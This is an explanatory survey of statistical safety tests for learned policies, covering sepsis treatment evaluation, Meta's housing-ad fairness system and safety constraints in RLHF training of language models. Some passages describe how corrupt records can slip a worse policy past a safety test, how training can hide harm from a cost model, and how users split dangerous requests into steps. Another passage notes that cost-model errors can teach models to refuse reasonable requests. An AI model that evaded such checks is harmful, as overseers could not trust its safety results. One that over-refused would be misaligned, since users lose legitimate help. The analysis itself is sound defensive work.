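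*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) fits these probabilities on one part of the records and selects the model on another. It raises any probability below 0.0001 to that level, then rescales the probabilities. This keeps the weight for a single decision below about 10,000, but it adds no evidence about actions nobody took. The paper also limits the weights in its main analysis and repeats the analysis without that limit, which shows how much the result depends on a few extreme weights.

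Comparing the fitted model with the records can reveal some of its errors. Among decisions where the model gave an action a 20% chance, doctors should have taken that action about 20% of the time. A doubly robust estimate offers some protection against errors in the fitted model if the model of outcomes is accurate. Fitted probabilities can even work better than known ones. If a lottery meant to assign 20% of borrowers to a repayment plan happens to assign 23%, weights based on 23% correct for the chance difference.

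The best remedy is to assign some actions at random and log their probabilities, as the researchers in the insulin experiment did. If staff can override the program, the lender or hospital also needs to record the overrides, because the logged probabilities apply to the program's recommendations and not to the actions staff took.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

A fitted probability can pass that check and still be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical files, but a doctor at the bedside can see that half of them are severely ill. Doctors give strong treatment to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others, and weak treatment to the rest. Strong treatment is better for everyone:

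| Policy | Deaths, severely ill | Deaths, less ill | True death rate | Rate estimated from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 32% | 9% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Strong treatment for all | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Weak treatment for all | 40% | 10% | 25% | 16% |

In the records, 125 of the 500 patients who got strong treatment died, compared with 80 of the 500 who got weak treatment. Judging by the files, each patient had a 50% chance of either treatment, so every record has a weight of 2. If a new policy must not cause more deaths than present practice, a safety test with enough such records will reject the helpful policy and pass the harmful one.

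A hidden cause can also produce a false gap between groups. Suppose doctors overlook the bedside signs in a second group of patients and in effect choose their treatment at random, so the estimates for that group are correct. The estimated death rate if everyone received the weak treatment is then 16% in the first group and 25% in the second, although the true rate is 25% in both.

Gottesman and colleagues explain that no statistical check can confirm that the records include every factor that affected both treatment and outcome, so someone who knows the disease has to make that judgement. The possibility of a missing factor also casts doubt on one of the AI Clinician's most striking results, that patients whose actual doses were closest to the program's recommendations died least often. If unusually sick patients tend to receive unusual doses, the same pattern would appear even if following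 the program had no benefit.

Researchers can create a hidden cause themselves when they compress the records. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups of similar cases and repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices. The 2021 sepsis study found that states that mix unlike patients bias the learned policy towards inaction, as the mixture of severely and less severely ill patients does here. It reduced this problem by forming the states with more weight on features related to outcomes and treatments.

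### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

When a hospital can't rule out a hidden cause, it can calculate how much the answer would change for a given strength. Sensitivity analysis does this with a number Γ (gamma). It assumes that a patient's true odds of receiving a treatment differ from the odds based on the file by at most a factor of Γ. If b is the probability based on the file, and the new policy always gives the treatment, the patient's correct weight lies between

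1 + (1/b − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/b − 1)

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden cause. In the example, b is 0.5, so the odds of getting strong treatment based on the file are 1 to 1. The true odds are 4 to 1 for the severely ill and 1 to 4 for the others. Γ is therefore 4, and each weight lies between 1.25 and 5.

The weights for weak treatment must still add up to 1,000, because those 500 patients represent all 1,000. Their 80 deaths could therefore count as anything from 100 to 400:

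| Γ | Possible death rate with weak treatment for all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 13.3% to 20% |
| 2 | 12% to 24% |
| 4 | 10% to 40% |

The range for Γ = 4 includes the true rate of 25%. The table also shows that the original conclusion was fragile, since weak treatment for all looks no worse than present practice only if Γ is below about 1.56. Reporting that figure lets doctors judge whether a stronger hidden cause is plausible. As a rough guide, they can remove a known factor such as blood pressure from the records and see how much the odds of treatment change.

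These ranges don't include sampling error, and they widen quickly when there are several decisions. With b = 0.5 and Γ = 1.5 at each of ten steps, the highest possible weight for a history is about 58 times the lowest. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* presents a method whose guarantees account for limited data and hidden causes. The guarantees cover the whole distribution of losses as well as the average.

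One value of Γ for every decision may be too strict in some states and too lenient in others. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) therefore uses an approximate measure of sensitivity that varies with the patient's state and the treatment. The paper tests this measure in a sepsis simulator after hiding which patients had diabetes. For diabetic patients, the unadjusted measure gave results closest to those based on the true sensitivity. This is encouraging, but each comparison used only ten simulated histories, and the same check can't be made in a real hospital, where the true sensitivity is unknown.

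### When practice changes

Importance weights can mislead if patients' responses to treatment change over time. Suppose an old and a new treatment are equally good. In the first year, 20% of patients die on either treatment, and 900 of 1,000 get the old one. Better nursing cuts deaths to 10% in the second year, when 900 of 1,000 get the new one. If a hospital pools the records, the death rate is 19% with the old treatment and 11% with the new one. If it compares patients within each year, the difference disappears.

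Dated records can reveal past changes of this kind. Zhao recommends testing policies on later periods and at other sites, because a random split mixes old and new practice in both halves, which hides the change. The AI Clinician's test at other hospitals was valuable for this reason, but its records ran from 2003 to 2016 and overlapped with the training data, which covered 2001 to 2012. The test therefore gave little evidence of how the policy would perform in later years.

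No record can show what will change next. One remedy is to assume a maximum rate of change and widen the bound accordingly. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 directly relevant records per quarter, δ is 0.05, and the rate of harm changes by at most 0.3 percentage points a quarter. To bound the rate in the coming quarter, it has to add these margins, in percentage points, to the measured rate:

| Records used | Sampling error | Drift | Total |
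|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 3.9 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Last 4 quarters | 1.9 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| Last 16 quarters | 1.0 | 2.55 | 3.5 |

Four quarters of records work best here, because older records reduce sampling error but are less relevant. The bound is also valid only for a limited time, because each further quarter adds 0.3 points unless new records replace the old ones, and a sudden change, such as a new disease, may exceed the assumed maximum. Zhao therefore recommends monitoring outcomes for each subgroup after deployment, and reviewing or withdrawing the policy if conditions change substantially.

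### Wrong outcomes and wrong groups

Records can misrepresent what happened even without data-entry errors. Jeter and colleagues note that within one four-hour period, a patient's blood pressure may collapse, a doctor give a vasopressor, and the pressure recover. The summary of that period can show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so a program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Zhao adds that a recorded treatment may be only an order, which staff may not have carried out.

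Missing outcomes cause bias if they are missing for a reason related to health. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) examines sepsis records in which some patients left intensive care within 48 hours. It compares estimates based only on complete records with estimates that give extra weight to patients who resembled those who left early. In most cases the weighting raised the estimated value of a policy, probably because patients who leave early tend to be doing well. The weighting depends on a model of why data are missing, and the observed records can't fully confirm that model.

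Errors in recorded group membership can hide unequal harm. Suppose a policy harms 2% of 900 people in group A and 10% of 100 people in group B, and the records assign 10% of each group to the other. The recorded group B then contains 90 people from B and 90 from A, and its harm rate is 6%. The recorded rate for A is 2.1%. The measured gap is about 4 points instead of 8, so the policy would appear to meet a 5-point limit that it actually violates. Companies that infer race from other data, as some advertisers do, face the same problem.

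The lender or hospital can't detect these errors from the records alone and needs a smaller sample with reliable labels. Suppose that, in this sample, half of the people recorded as B and 98.8% of those recorded as A are labelled correctly. The lender or hospital can then solve two equations to recover the true harm rates of 10% and 2%. This works only if mislabelled people suffer harm at the same rate as others in their true group.

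When some group labels are missing, a hospital can still calculate the highest and lowest possible rates of harm for a group. Suppose 5 of 100 people known to be in group B suffered harm, and so did 5 of 50 people whose group is unknown. If only the harmed people among the 50 belong to B, its rate is 10/105, or 9.5%. If only the unharmed people do, its rate is 5/145, or 3.4%. Even without sampling error, the hospital could not tell whether B's rate was within a 5% limit.

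### A few corrupt records

Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), asked how many false records it takes to get a bad policy past a safety test. Their imagined attacker adds invented histories with the highest possible return and the largest possible importance weight. Accidents can have similar effects, and Ozisik and Thomas mention badly written doctors' notes and an insulin pump that runs on the wrong settings for a morning.

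Ozisik and Thomas repeated the test 750 times in a diabetes simulator, starting with 1,500 genuine records. The existing policy had an average return of 0.218 and the new one 0.145. With self-normalised weights, adding one false record was enough for the worse policy to pass. With ordinary weights it took 49 false records, or 3.2% of the enlarged data set. They found the same numbers in a simple navigation task.

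It is easy to see why one record is enough. Suppose the genuine weights add up to 1,500 and the false record has a weight of 1,500 and a return of 1. The self-normalised estimate is then

(1,500 × 0.145 + 1,500 × 1) / 3,000 ≈ 0.57

Hoeffding's margin, calculated as though the weights caused no complications, is only 0.03, so the lower bound is far above 0.218.

Ordinary weights resist longer because Hoeffding's margin grows with the largest possible weight. That weight also determines how much each false record adds, so its size largely cancels out. With n genuine records, an attacker needs k false ones, where k is roughly

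√( n × ln(1/δ) / 2 )

With δ = 0.05 and 1,500 records, the exact calculation gives 49 as the number of false records needed to defeat the test, which matches what Ozisik and Thomas found. With 150,000 records the number is about 475, or only 0.3% of the data, so the share of false records needed falls as the data set grows. Separate tests for each group are also vulnerable, since about 14 false records would defeat a test based on 100 genuine ones.

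As a remedy, Ozisik and Thomas propose Panacea, an algorithm that caps the importance weights. If the cap were 10 in the example above and affected no genuine record, the false record would raise the estimate only from 0.145 to about 0.151. The user specifies the maximum number of corrupt records and how far they may raise the bound, and the algorithm calculates the cap. In the diabetes test with self-normalised weights, the strictest setting raised the number of false records needed from 1 to 65, while the loosest setting left it at 1.

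A low cap also shrinks genuine weights, so good policies fail the test more often. The guarantee holds only if the user's maximum is correct, which the records can't confirm. Someone who knows the field may spot some impossible histories, but a false record can look like a rare genuine event. A safety test that discarded every rare event would miss the harms it is meant to detect.

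## A fairness limit in use: Meta's housing advertisements

In January 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using reinforcement learning to limit demographic gaps in who sees housing advertisements in the United States. It did so under a settlement with the US Justice Department, which had sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, a law against housing discrimination.

The complaint covered both targeting and delivery. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an advertisement, such as all adults in one city. Delivery is the platform's choice of which of those people see it. Even if an advertiser targets everybody, a program that favours people who are likely to click may show the advertisement mostly to one group. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's programs used information related to sex and race to predict which advertisements would be relevant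 to which users, and that this skewed delivery.

Meta denied any wrongdoing. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, the settlement required Meta to pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. Meta also stopped using a tool that delivered housing advertisements to people who resembled other users, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which corrects delivery while an advertisement runs. A court would oversee the agreement until June 27, 2026.

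### How Meta measures a gap

Meta counts impressions. One impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. For each group,

delivery ratio = the advertisement's impressions shown to the group / all its impressions

eligible ratio = recent impressions received by eligible users in the group / recent impressions received by all eligible users

Eligible users are those who fit the advertiser's targeting, and "recent" means within the last 30 days. The settlement limits what it calls the "variance", which is not the variance of statistics:

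variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men get 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. One impression in ten would have to go to a man instead of a woman to match the eligible ratios.

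With several groups, the variance can be small even when an advertisement completely excludes a small group. Suppose the eligible ratios are 65% for white users, 18% for Hispanic users, 10% for Black users and 7% for everyone else. If an advertisement reaches no Black users and their share goes to white users, its variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%, which satisfies the looser of the settlement's two limits.

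### The targets

The settlement doesn't require every advertisement to stay within a limit. It sets a minimum for "coverage", the percentage of housing advertisements that do. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, gives the targets and the results for January to April 2024:

| Limit on variance | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
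|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta had to keep race variance to at most 10% in 72.2% of the larger advertisements by April 2023, 76.1% by August and 81.0% by the end of the year. The other 19% may have any variance.

Unlike the Seldonian algorithms, which test a policy before anyone uses it, this arrangement checks advertisements after Meta has delivered them. Meta therefore doesn't need importance weights to estimate what a new policy would do. But people have already missed the advertisements by the time a report reveals a gap.

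### Raising and lowering bids

When a user is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds an auction among the candidates. The highest total bid wins, and the system changes a housing advertisement's total by a multiplier:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

If the highest total in the auction is 10, a housing advertisement with a bid of 4 and a quality score of 2 loses with a total of 6. Multiplying its bid by 2 would bring it level. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's own account of the design, describes one fixed multiplier for all increases, set high enough to win about 40% of past auctions.

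A learned controller decides when to use the multiplier. Meta trains one controller for sex and another for race, each with these parts:

- **State.** A list of numbers summarises the user's activity, and a plus or minus sign for each group shows whether the advertisement has so far reached too many or too few of its members.
- **Action.** The controller either raises the bid or leaves it alone.
- **Reward.** After every k impressions, the reward is the number that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served ones. If women are under-served, and 60 of the next 100 impressions go to women and 40 to men, the reward is 20.

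Raising a bid doesn't affect which user comes next, so Timmaraju and colleagues treat the problem much like a contextual bandit. But the reward covers a whole batch of users, so they train a neural network to give each user a score, with the scores in a batch adding up to the batch's reward. In the example, the 100 scores should add up to 20. The controller then raises the bid for users with positive scores.

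Meta leaves recorded sex and estimated race out of the summary of each user, and the controller never receives them for an individual. But the correct score is +1 for a member of an under-served group and −1 for a member of an over-served one, so to predict it, the network has to learn which patterns of activity are typical of each group. The system therefore still changes bids according to what a person's activity suggests about their sex or race.

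The training data came from a simulator that reran auctions from Meta's logs and raised bids at random. Timmaraju and colleagues kept only the batches in which every action was an increase, because they did not expect an unchanged bid to produce an impression. They also added a copy of each batch with the under-served and over-served groups swapped, so that both situations appeared equally often in training. The policy stayed fixed after training.

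The system raises a bid only if both controllers vote to raise it. In one version, every decision to leave a bid alone becomes a decision to lower it. If that includes tied votes, the system lowers the bid for a man from an under-served racial group whenever men are over-served.

Meta compared both versions with ordinary delivery, first in the simulator and then in a two-week live experiment. The table shows how far each version reduced the share of advertisements with a variance above 10%:

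| Version | Sex, simulated | Sex, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raise and lower | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

If 40% of advertisements had exceeded the limit for race, the better version would have reduced that to about 18% in live use, compared with the 13% predicted by the simulator. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to auctions that the simulator doesn't reproduce perfectly.

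### Estimated race and deliberate noise

Users report their sex in their profiles, but Meta has no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a surname and a postcode with US census figures to give a probability for each group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is above 50%, so someone with a 55% chance of being white and a 45% chance of being Black counts as white. Assigning people to the wrong group can make a gap between groups look smaller, as in the earlier example, where mislabelling reduced a difference of 8 points to about 4.

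Meta also adds random noise to the impression counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. The counts arrive in batches, and Meta adds new noise to each one. If the noise is typically 10 impressions per batch of 100, the typical error is 10% after one batch. After 100 batches, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error is 100 in 10,000 impressions, or 1%. The measurements are therefore least reliable for advertisements with few impressions.

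Guidehouse measured the noise's effect by having Meta process the same invented data 30 times. For one advertisement, the measured race variance ranged from 1.67% to 12.47% across these runs. Averaged over all advertisements, noise raised the variance from 5.67% to 5.90%, because random errors tend to make a well-balanced advertisement look unbalanced. The noise therefore probably made Meta's overall results look slightly worse than they were.

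### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse a table with one row for each housing advertisement, showing the eligible and delivered impressions for each group. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these tables and got exactly the same figures as Meta.

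That confirms the arithmetic, but Meta supplied the counts with noise already added. Guidehouse had no access to records of individual users or impressions. To test the earlier steps, it invented 10 million users with surnames and postcodes, along with 10,000 advertisements, and compared Meta's processing with its own. Meta's samples of users resembled random samples, and the numbers in each racial group agreed to within about 0.02%. This shows that Meta carried out the method as described, but not how often the method identifies a real person's race correctly.

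These tests did uncover a fault in the samples Meta uses to estimate eligible ratios. Each sample should contain up to 6,000 users. According to Guidehouse's March 2024 report, questions about the invented data led Meta to discover that about one sample in ten had returned fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Meta introduced a correction in January 2024.

Another problem was that the calculations for early 2024 had left out 30,063 housing advertisements that also carried another label, such as "employment". The reviewer, Guidehouse, learned of this only because Meta disclosed it. Including these advertisements lowered coverage for race at the 10% limit from 81.4% to 80.5% among advertisements with at least 300 impressions. When Guidehouse also made worst-case corrections for small samples and inconsistent counts, the figure fell to 80.3%, just above the required 80.1%.

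Meta's margin is so small that technical choices could affect whether it passes. In the invented data, raising the threshold for assigning race from 50% to 60% lowered the corresponding coverage by about 0.6 points, from 89.1% to 88.5%. A similar drop in the real data would have put Meta below the target. Guidehouse considers the 50% threshold reasonable because financial firms commonly use thresholds of 50% to 60%.

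### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by buying advertisements. They ran each one twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each of the six on three audiences to measure race and three to measure sex, making 36 pairs. Every advertisement had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

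Imana and colleagues drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Meta reports the region of the people who see an advertisement, but not their race. The researchers therefore picked Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another, so that they could tell a viewer's race from their region.

Race variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs where it was measured, and the system brought it below 5% in 15 of them. Sex variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the system, so there was less to correct.

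One weakness is that outsiders can't see the eligible ratios. Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system on, which assumes that the system works. That gave 42% for Black users and 58% for white users. They partly checked this against Meta's estimates of how many people on each list had accounts, which implied a similar split of 43% and 57%.

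The system reduced variance, but with it on, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.02% higher. These are largely the same effect, because spending a fixed $20 to reach fewer people raises the cost per person. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two versions ran on different audiences and may have faced different competition.

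There were also signs of levelling down with the hair advertisement, which normally went mostly to Black women. In four of its six pairs, both of the groups being compared saw less of it when the system was on. Three of those four pairs compared men and women, and the other compared Black and white users. In a fifth pair, one group saw much less of it and the other had no matching gain. Six pairs are too few to show how often this happens to real housing advertisements, but the settlement has no rule against it. Meta could prevent it by requiring that an advertisement's total reach not fall.

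Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In another 36 comparisons, this nearly always reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. The higher cost therefore seems to come from Meta's design, not from fairness itself. But splitting a budget this way means sorting individuals by race, which Meta designed its system to avoid. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to do the sorting for them, using its estimates.

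Meta had also chosen to extend the system to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement's targets don't cover, and announced this plan in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any label. Variance stayed above 10% in every employment and credit run. The test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less where Meta had no target to meet.

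### The dispute over the metric

Timmaraju and colleagues defend the eligible audience as a baseline because it doesn't depend on Meta's ranking programs, whose bias the system is supposed to correct. It also allows for an advertiser's legitimate choices. A landlord advertising in a mostly Hispanic town, for example, shouldn't have to reach an audience with the racial mix of the whole country. Meta's rules stop housing advertisers from targeting by sex or postcode, which limits how far they can skew the baseline.

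They also relate the metric to the two standard definitions of group fairness. Matching the eligible ratio resembles equal opportunity if targeting identifies the people who qualify for an advertisement, and demographic parity if targeting only roughly describes who might be interested.

Both comparisons are loose, because those definitions count people, whereas Meta counts impressions. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives men and women equal numbers of impressions. If the eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the advertisement. They recommend measuring the number of different people reached.

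The baseline has a similar problem, because it gives more weight to users who have recently seen more advertisements. Imana and colleagues say the weights count all advertisements, but Guidehouse says they count only housing advertisements. If Guidehouse is right, past bias can enter the baseline. Suppose an audience has 500 men and 500 women, and in the past month each man saw four housing advertisements and each woman saw two. Men's eligible ratio is then two-thirds. If men also receive two-thirds of a new advertisement's impressions, the variance is zero and the system makes no correction.

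Coverage also counts every advertisement equally, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets while leaving the largest campaigns uncorrected. To gauge the possible effect, Imana and colleagues sampled nearly 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. If the largest housing campaigns made up the 19% that are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, most impressions could fall outside the limit.

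This calculation shows what the settlement permits, and there is no evidence that Meta did this. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was slightly higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for all those with at least 300. That is slight evidence against it, but little evidence about campaigns with a million impressions. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would resolve the problem.

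Some critics would rather let users decide which advertisements are relevant. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends asking users which advertisements for economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on the platform's predictions. A woman could then tell Meta that she is looking for an apartment, even if its programs predict that she is unlikely to click on an apartment listing.

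### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system kept running after that date. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, recorded in July 2026 that Meta still required housing advertisers to identify themselves and accept restricted targeting. But Meta could keep those rules while weakening or switching off the correction of delivery.

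If the settlement ended on schedule, so did the coverage targets and the duty to report to an outside reviewer. Housing advertisements would then have no binding limit on their variance, like the employment and credit advertisements in the 2025 audit. Outsiders can still check the system as long as the housing label switches it on. The 36 paired campaigns cost only $1,440 in advertising.

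## High-confidence limits in training language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Developers train them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. If the reward model scores two responses at 2 and 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Developers then adjust the language model to increase its responses' scores, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

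Training a language model on scored responses is a contextual bandit problem in which the prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and the score is the reward. The model writes its response in small pieces called tokens, and one could treat each token as a separate decision, but the score arrives only when the response is complete.

Records of old responses are of little use because a language model has too many possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Developers avoid importance weights by having the new model write fresh responses and scoring those. This removes the overlap problem, but the result is reliable only if the scores are.

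### A separate score for harm

A single score for a response combines helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank responses separately on helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

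The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. These labels push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. For prompts x and responses y, the training problem is essentially

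maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

Dai and colleagues first required the harm score C(x, y) to be at most 0 for every response y to a prompt x, but they limited the average score instead because the stricter version is hard to guarantee. They enforced this limit by adjusting the weight on harm during training, which gave better results than any of seven fixed weights. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's.

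### Adding a safety test

That is a large improvement, but it gives no assurance that the next model the method trains will meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds the Seldonian safety test. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model on some of the prompts and keeps the rest for the test. The candidate responds to the test prompts, and the cost model scores the responses. HC-RLHF returns the candidate only if the upper bound on its average cost is at or below a limit τ. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

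During training, the candidate has to maximise reward under a deliberately cautious version of the limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K combines two margins of error, one for the small batch of responses available at each training step and one for the later test. The experiments multiply the first margin by 4 and the second by 2. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 10, each batch has 128 responses, the test has 4,000 prompts, and δ is 0.1. K times the standard deviation is about 5, so training aims for an average cost of about −5 when the limit is 0. The test adds a margin of only about 0.2, so a candidate that meets the training target should pass easily. The guarantee is approximate because the test uses Student's t-test.

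Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They first trained each one on the Alpaca data set to follow instructions. The reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails, a public set of human preferences. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF and with the instruction-trained starting model.

An experiment to measure the failure rate ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, each time with 1,000 resampled training examples, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed about 4% of the time. But since the test never rejected a candidate, the trials don't show what the test adds to cautious training.

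In another experiment, LLaMA3.2-3B was trained once with HC-RLHF and once with Safe RLHF at each of five limits. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Safe RLHF targets the limit itself, so it can be expected to miss sometimes. A fairer comparison would give it a target as cautious as HC-RLHF's.

HC-RLHF didn't reduce helpfulness. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared its responses with Safe RLHF's on 100 new prompts:

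| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

With only 100 prompts, the leads in harmlessness are near the limit of what chance could produce. The leads in helpfulness are clearer, but the safety test can't have caused them, because it doesn't change the candidate.

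### What a limit on average cost allows

The guarantee applies to the cost model's output, so its meaning depends on the scale of that output. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero is, because adding 5 to every cost leaves the differences between costs unchanged.

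This could make a limit of 0 very loose. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar cost model and found that the starting model's average cost was already about 0, although only 55% of its responses counted as safe. If the scale was similar in the earlier experiments, the 30 successes at a limit of 0 were not hard to achieve.

Even on a well-chosen scale, harmless responses can offset severely harmful ones. If 990 of 1,000 responses have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which meets a limit of 0. The test may also miss rare harms. A kind of response that appears once in 10,000 prompts has a 67% chance of not appearing in a test of 4,000 prompts.

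The 2026 paper's method, RAD, tries to control these rare harms by comparing all of the new model's costs with the starting model's. It sorts each set from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, and requires a minimum average improvement, which was 10 in the experiments. Ranks where the new model is worse count as zero, so a model can pass even if its worst response becomes more harmful. Suppose the starting model's costs are −10, −5, 5 and 10, and the new model's are −50, −20, 0 and 15. The improvements are 40, 15, 5 and 0, which average 15, so the new model passes. A version that compares only the worst quarter of responses would reject it.

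In the experiments, a version of RAD that concentrated on the worst responses did best. The cost model rated 97% of its responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged this version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%. But the reward model rated it less helpful. RAD changes the training target but doesn't add a held-out safety test. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) addresses the same problem with chance constraints.

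### When the cost model is wrong

A cost model can miss harmful responses, and training makes this problem more serious. Suppose 500 of a starting model's 1,000 responses are harmful and the cost model identifies 430 of them. If training replaces exactly those 430 with harmless responses, the cost model detects no harm, but 7% of the new model's responses are still harmful. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't solve this, because HC-RLHF uses the same cost model for training and testing.

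The errors are substantial. On test data, Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly classified 85–96% of responses as safe or unsafe, and picked the more harmful of two responses 70–76% of the time. Cost models also score harmless responses as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that Safe RLHF's cost model did this with a response about a jailbreak scene in a book. It attributes this error to the use of comparisons, which force the cost model to rank one response as more harmful even when both are harmless. Such errors can teach a language model to refuse reasonable requests.

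I think the most useful addition would be a test that doesn't rely on the cost model. People could label a random sample of the finished model's responses, and the developer could use their labels to calculate an exact bound on the rate of harm. As in the earlier medical example, finding no harm in 299 responses would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The labels would have errors too, since annotators agreed on safety only two-thirds of the time, but the model could not have learned to exploit those errors during training.

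*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and uses no learned reward models. Its method estimates from human feedback how small changes to the language model affect helpfulness and harm, and checks the limits using people's judgements of whether responses are safe. Methods that adjust a weight during training may produce models that break the limit along the way, and people may have to read those models' responses. A final test can't address this problem, so the paper's guarantee covers the whole process of collecting data.

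### When people use the model differently

HC-RLHF's guarantee depends on people sending the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. Suppose the average cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and 8 on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If 5% of prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers, the overall average is −1.5, which meets a limit of 0. If the share rises to 30%, the average becomes 1, which exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues mention handling such changes, including users rephrasing requests to avoid detection, as future work.

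Another gap is harm that builds up over a conversation. Dai and colleagues trained on single prompts and responses, and HC-RLHF has the same structure, but a user could ask for dangerous instructions in ten steps, each harmless by itself. To limit harm over a whole conversation, a developer would need a cost model that scores conversations and test users who react to what the language model writes.

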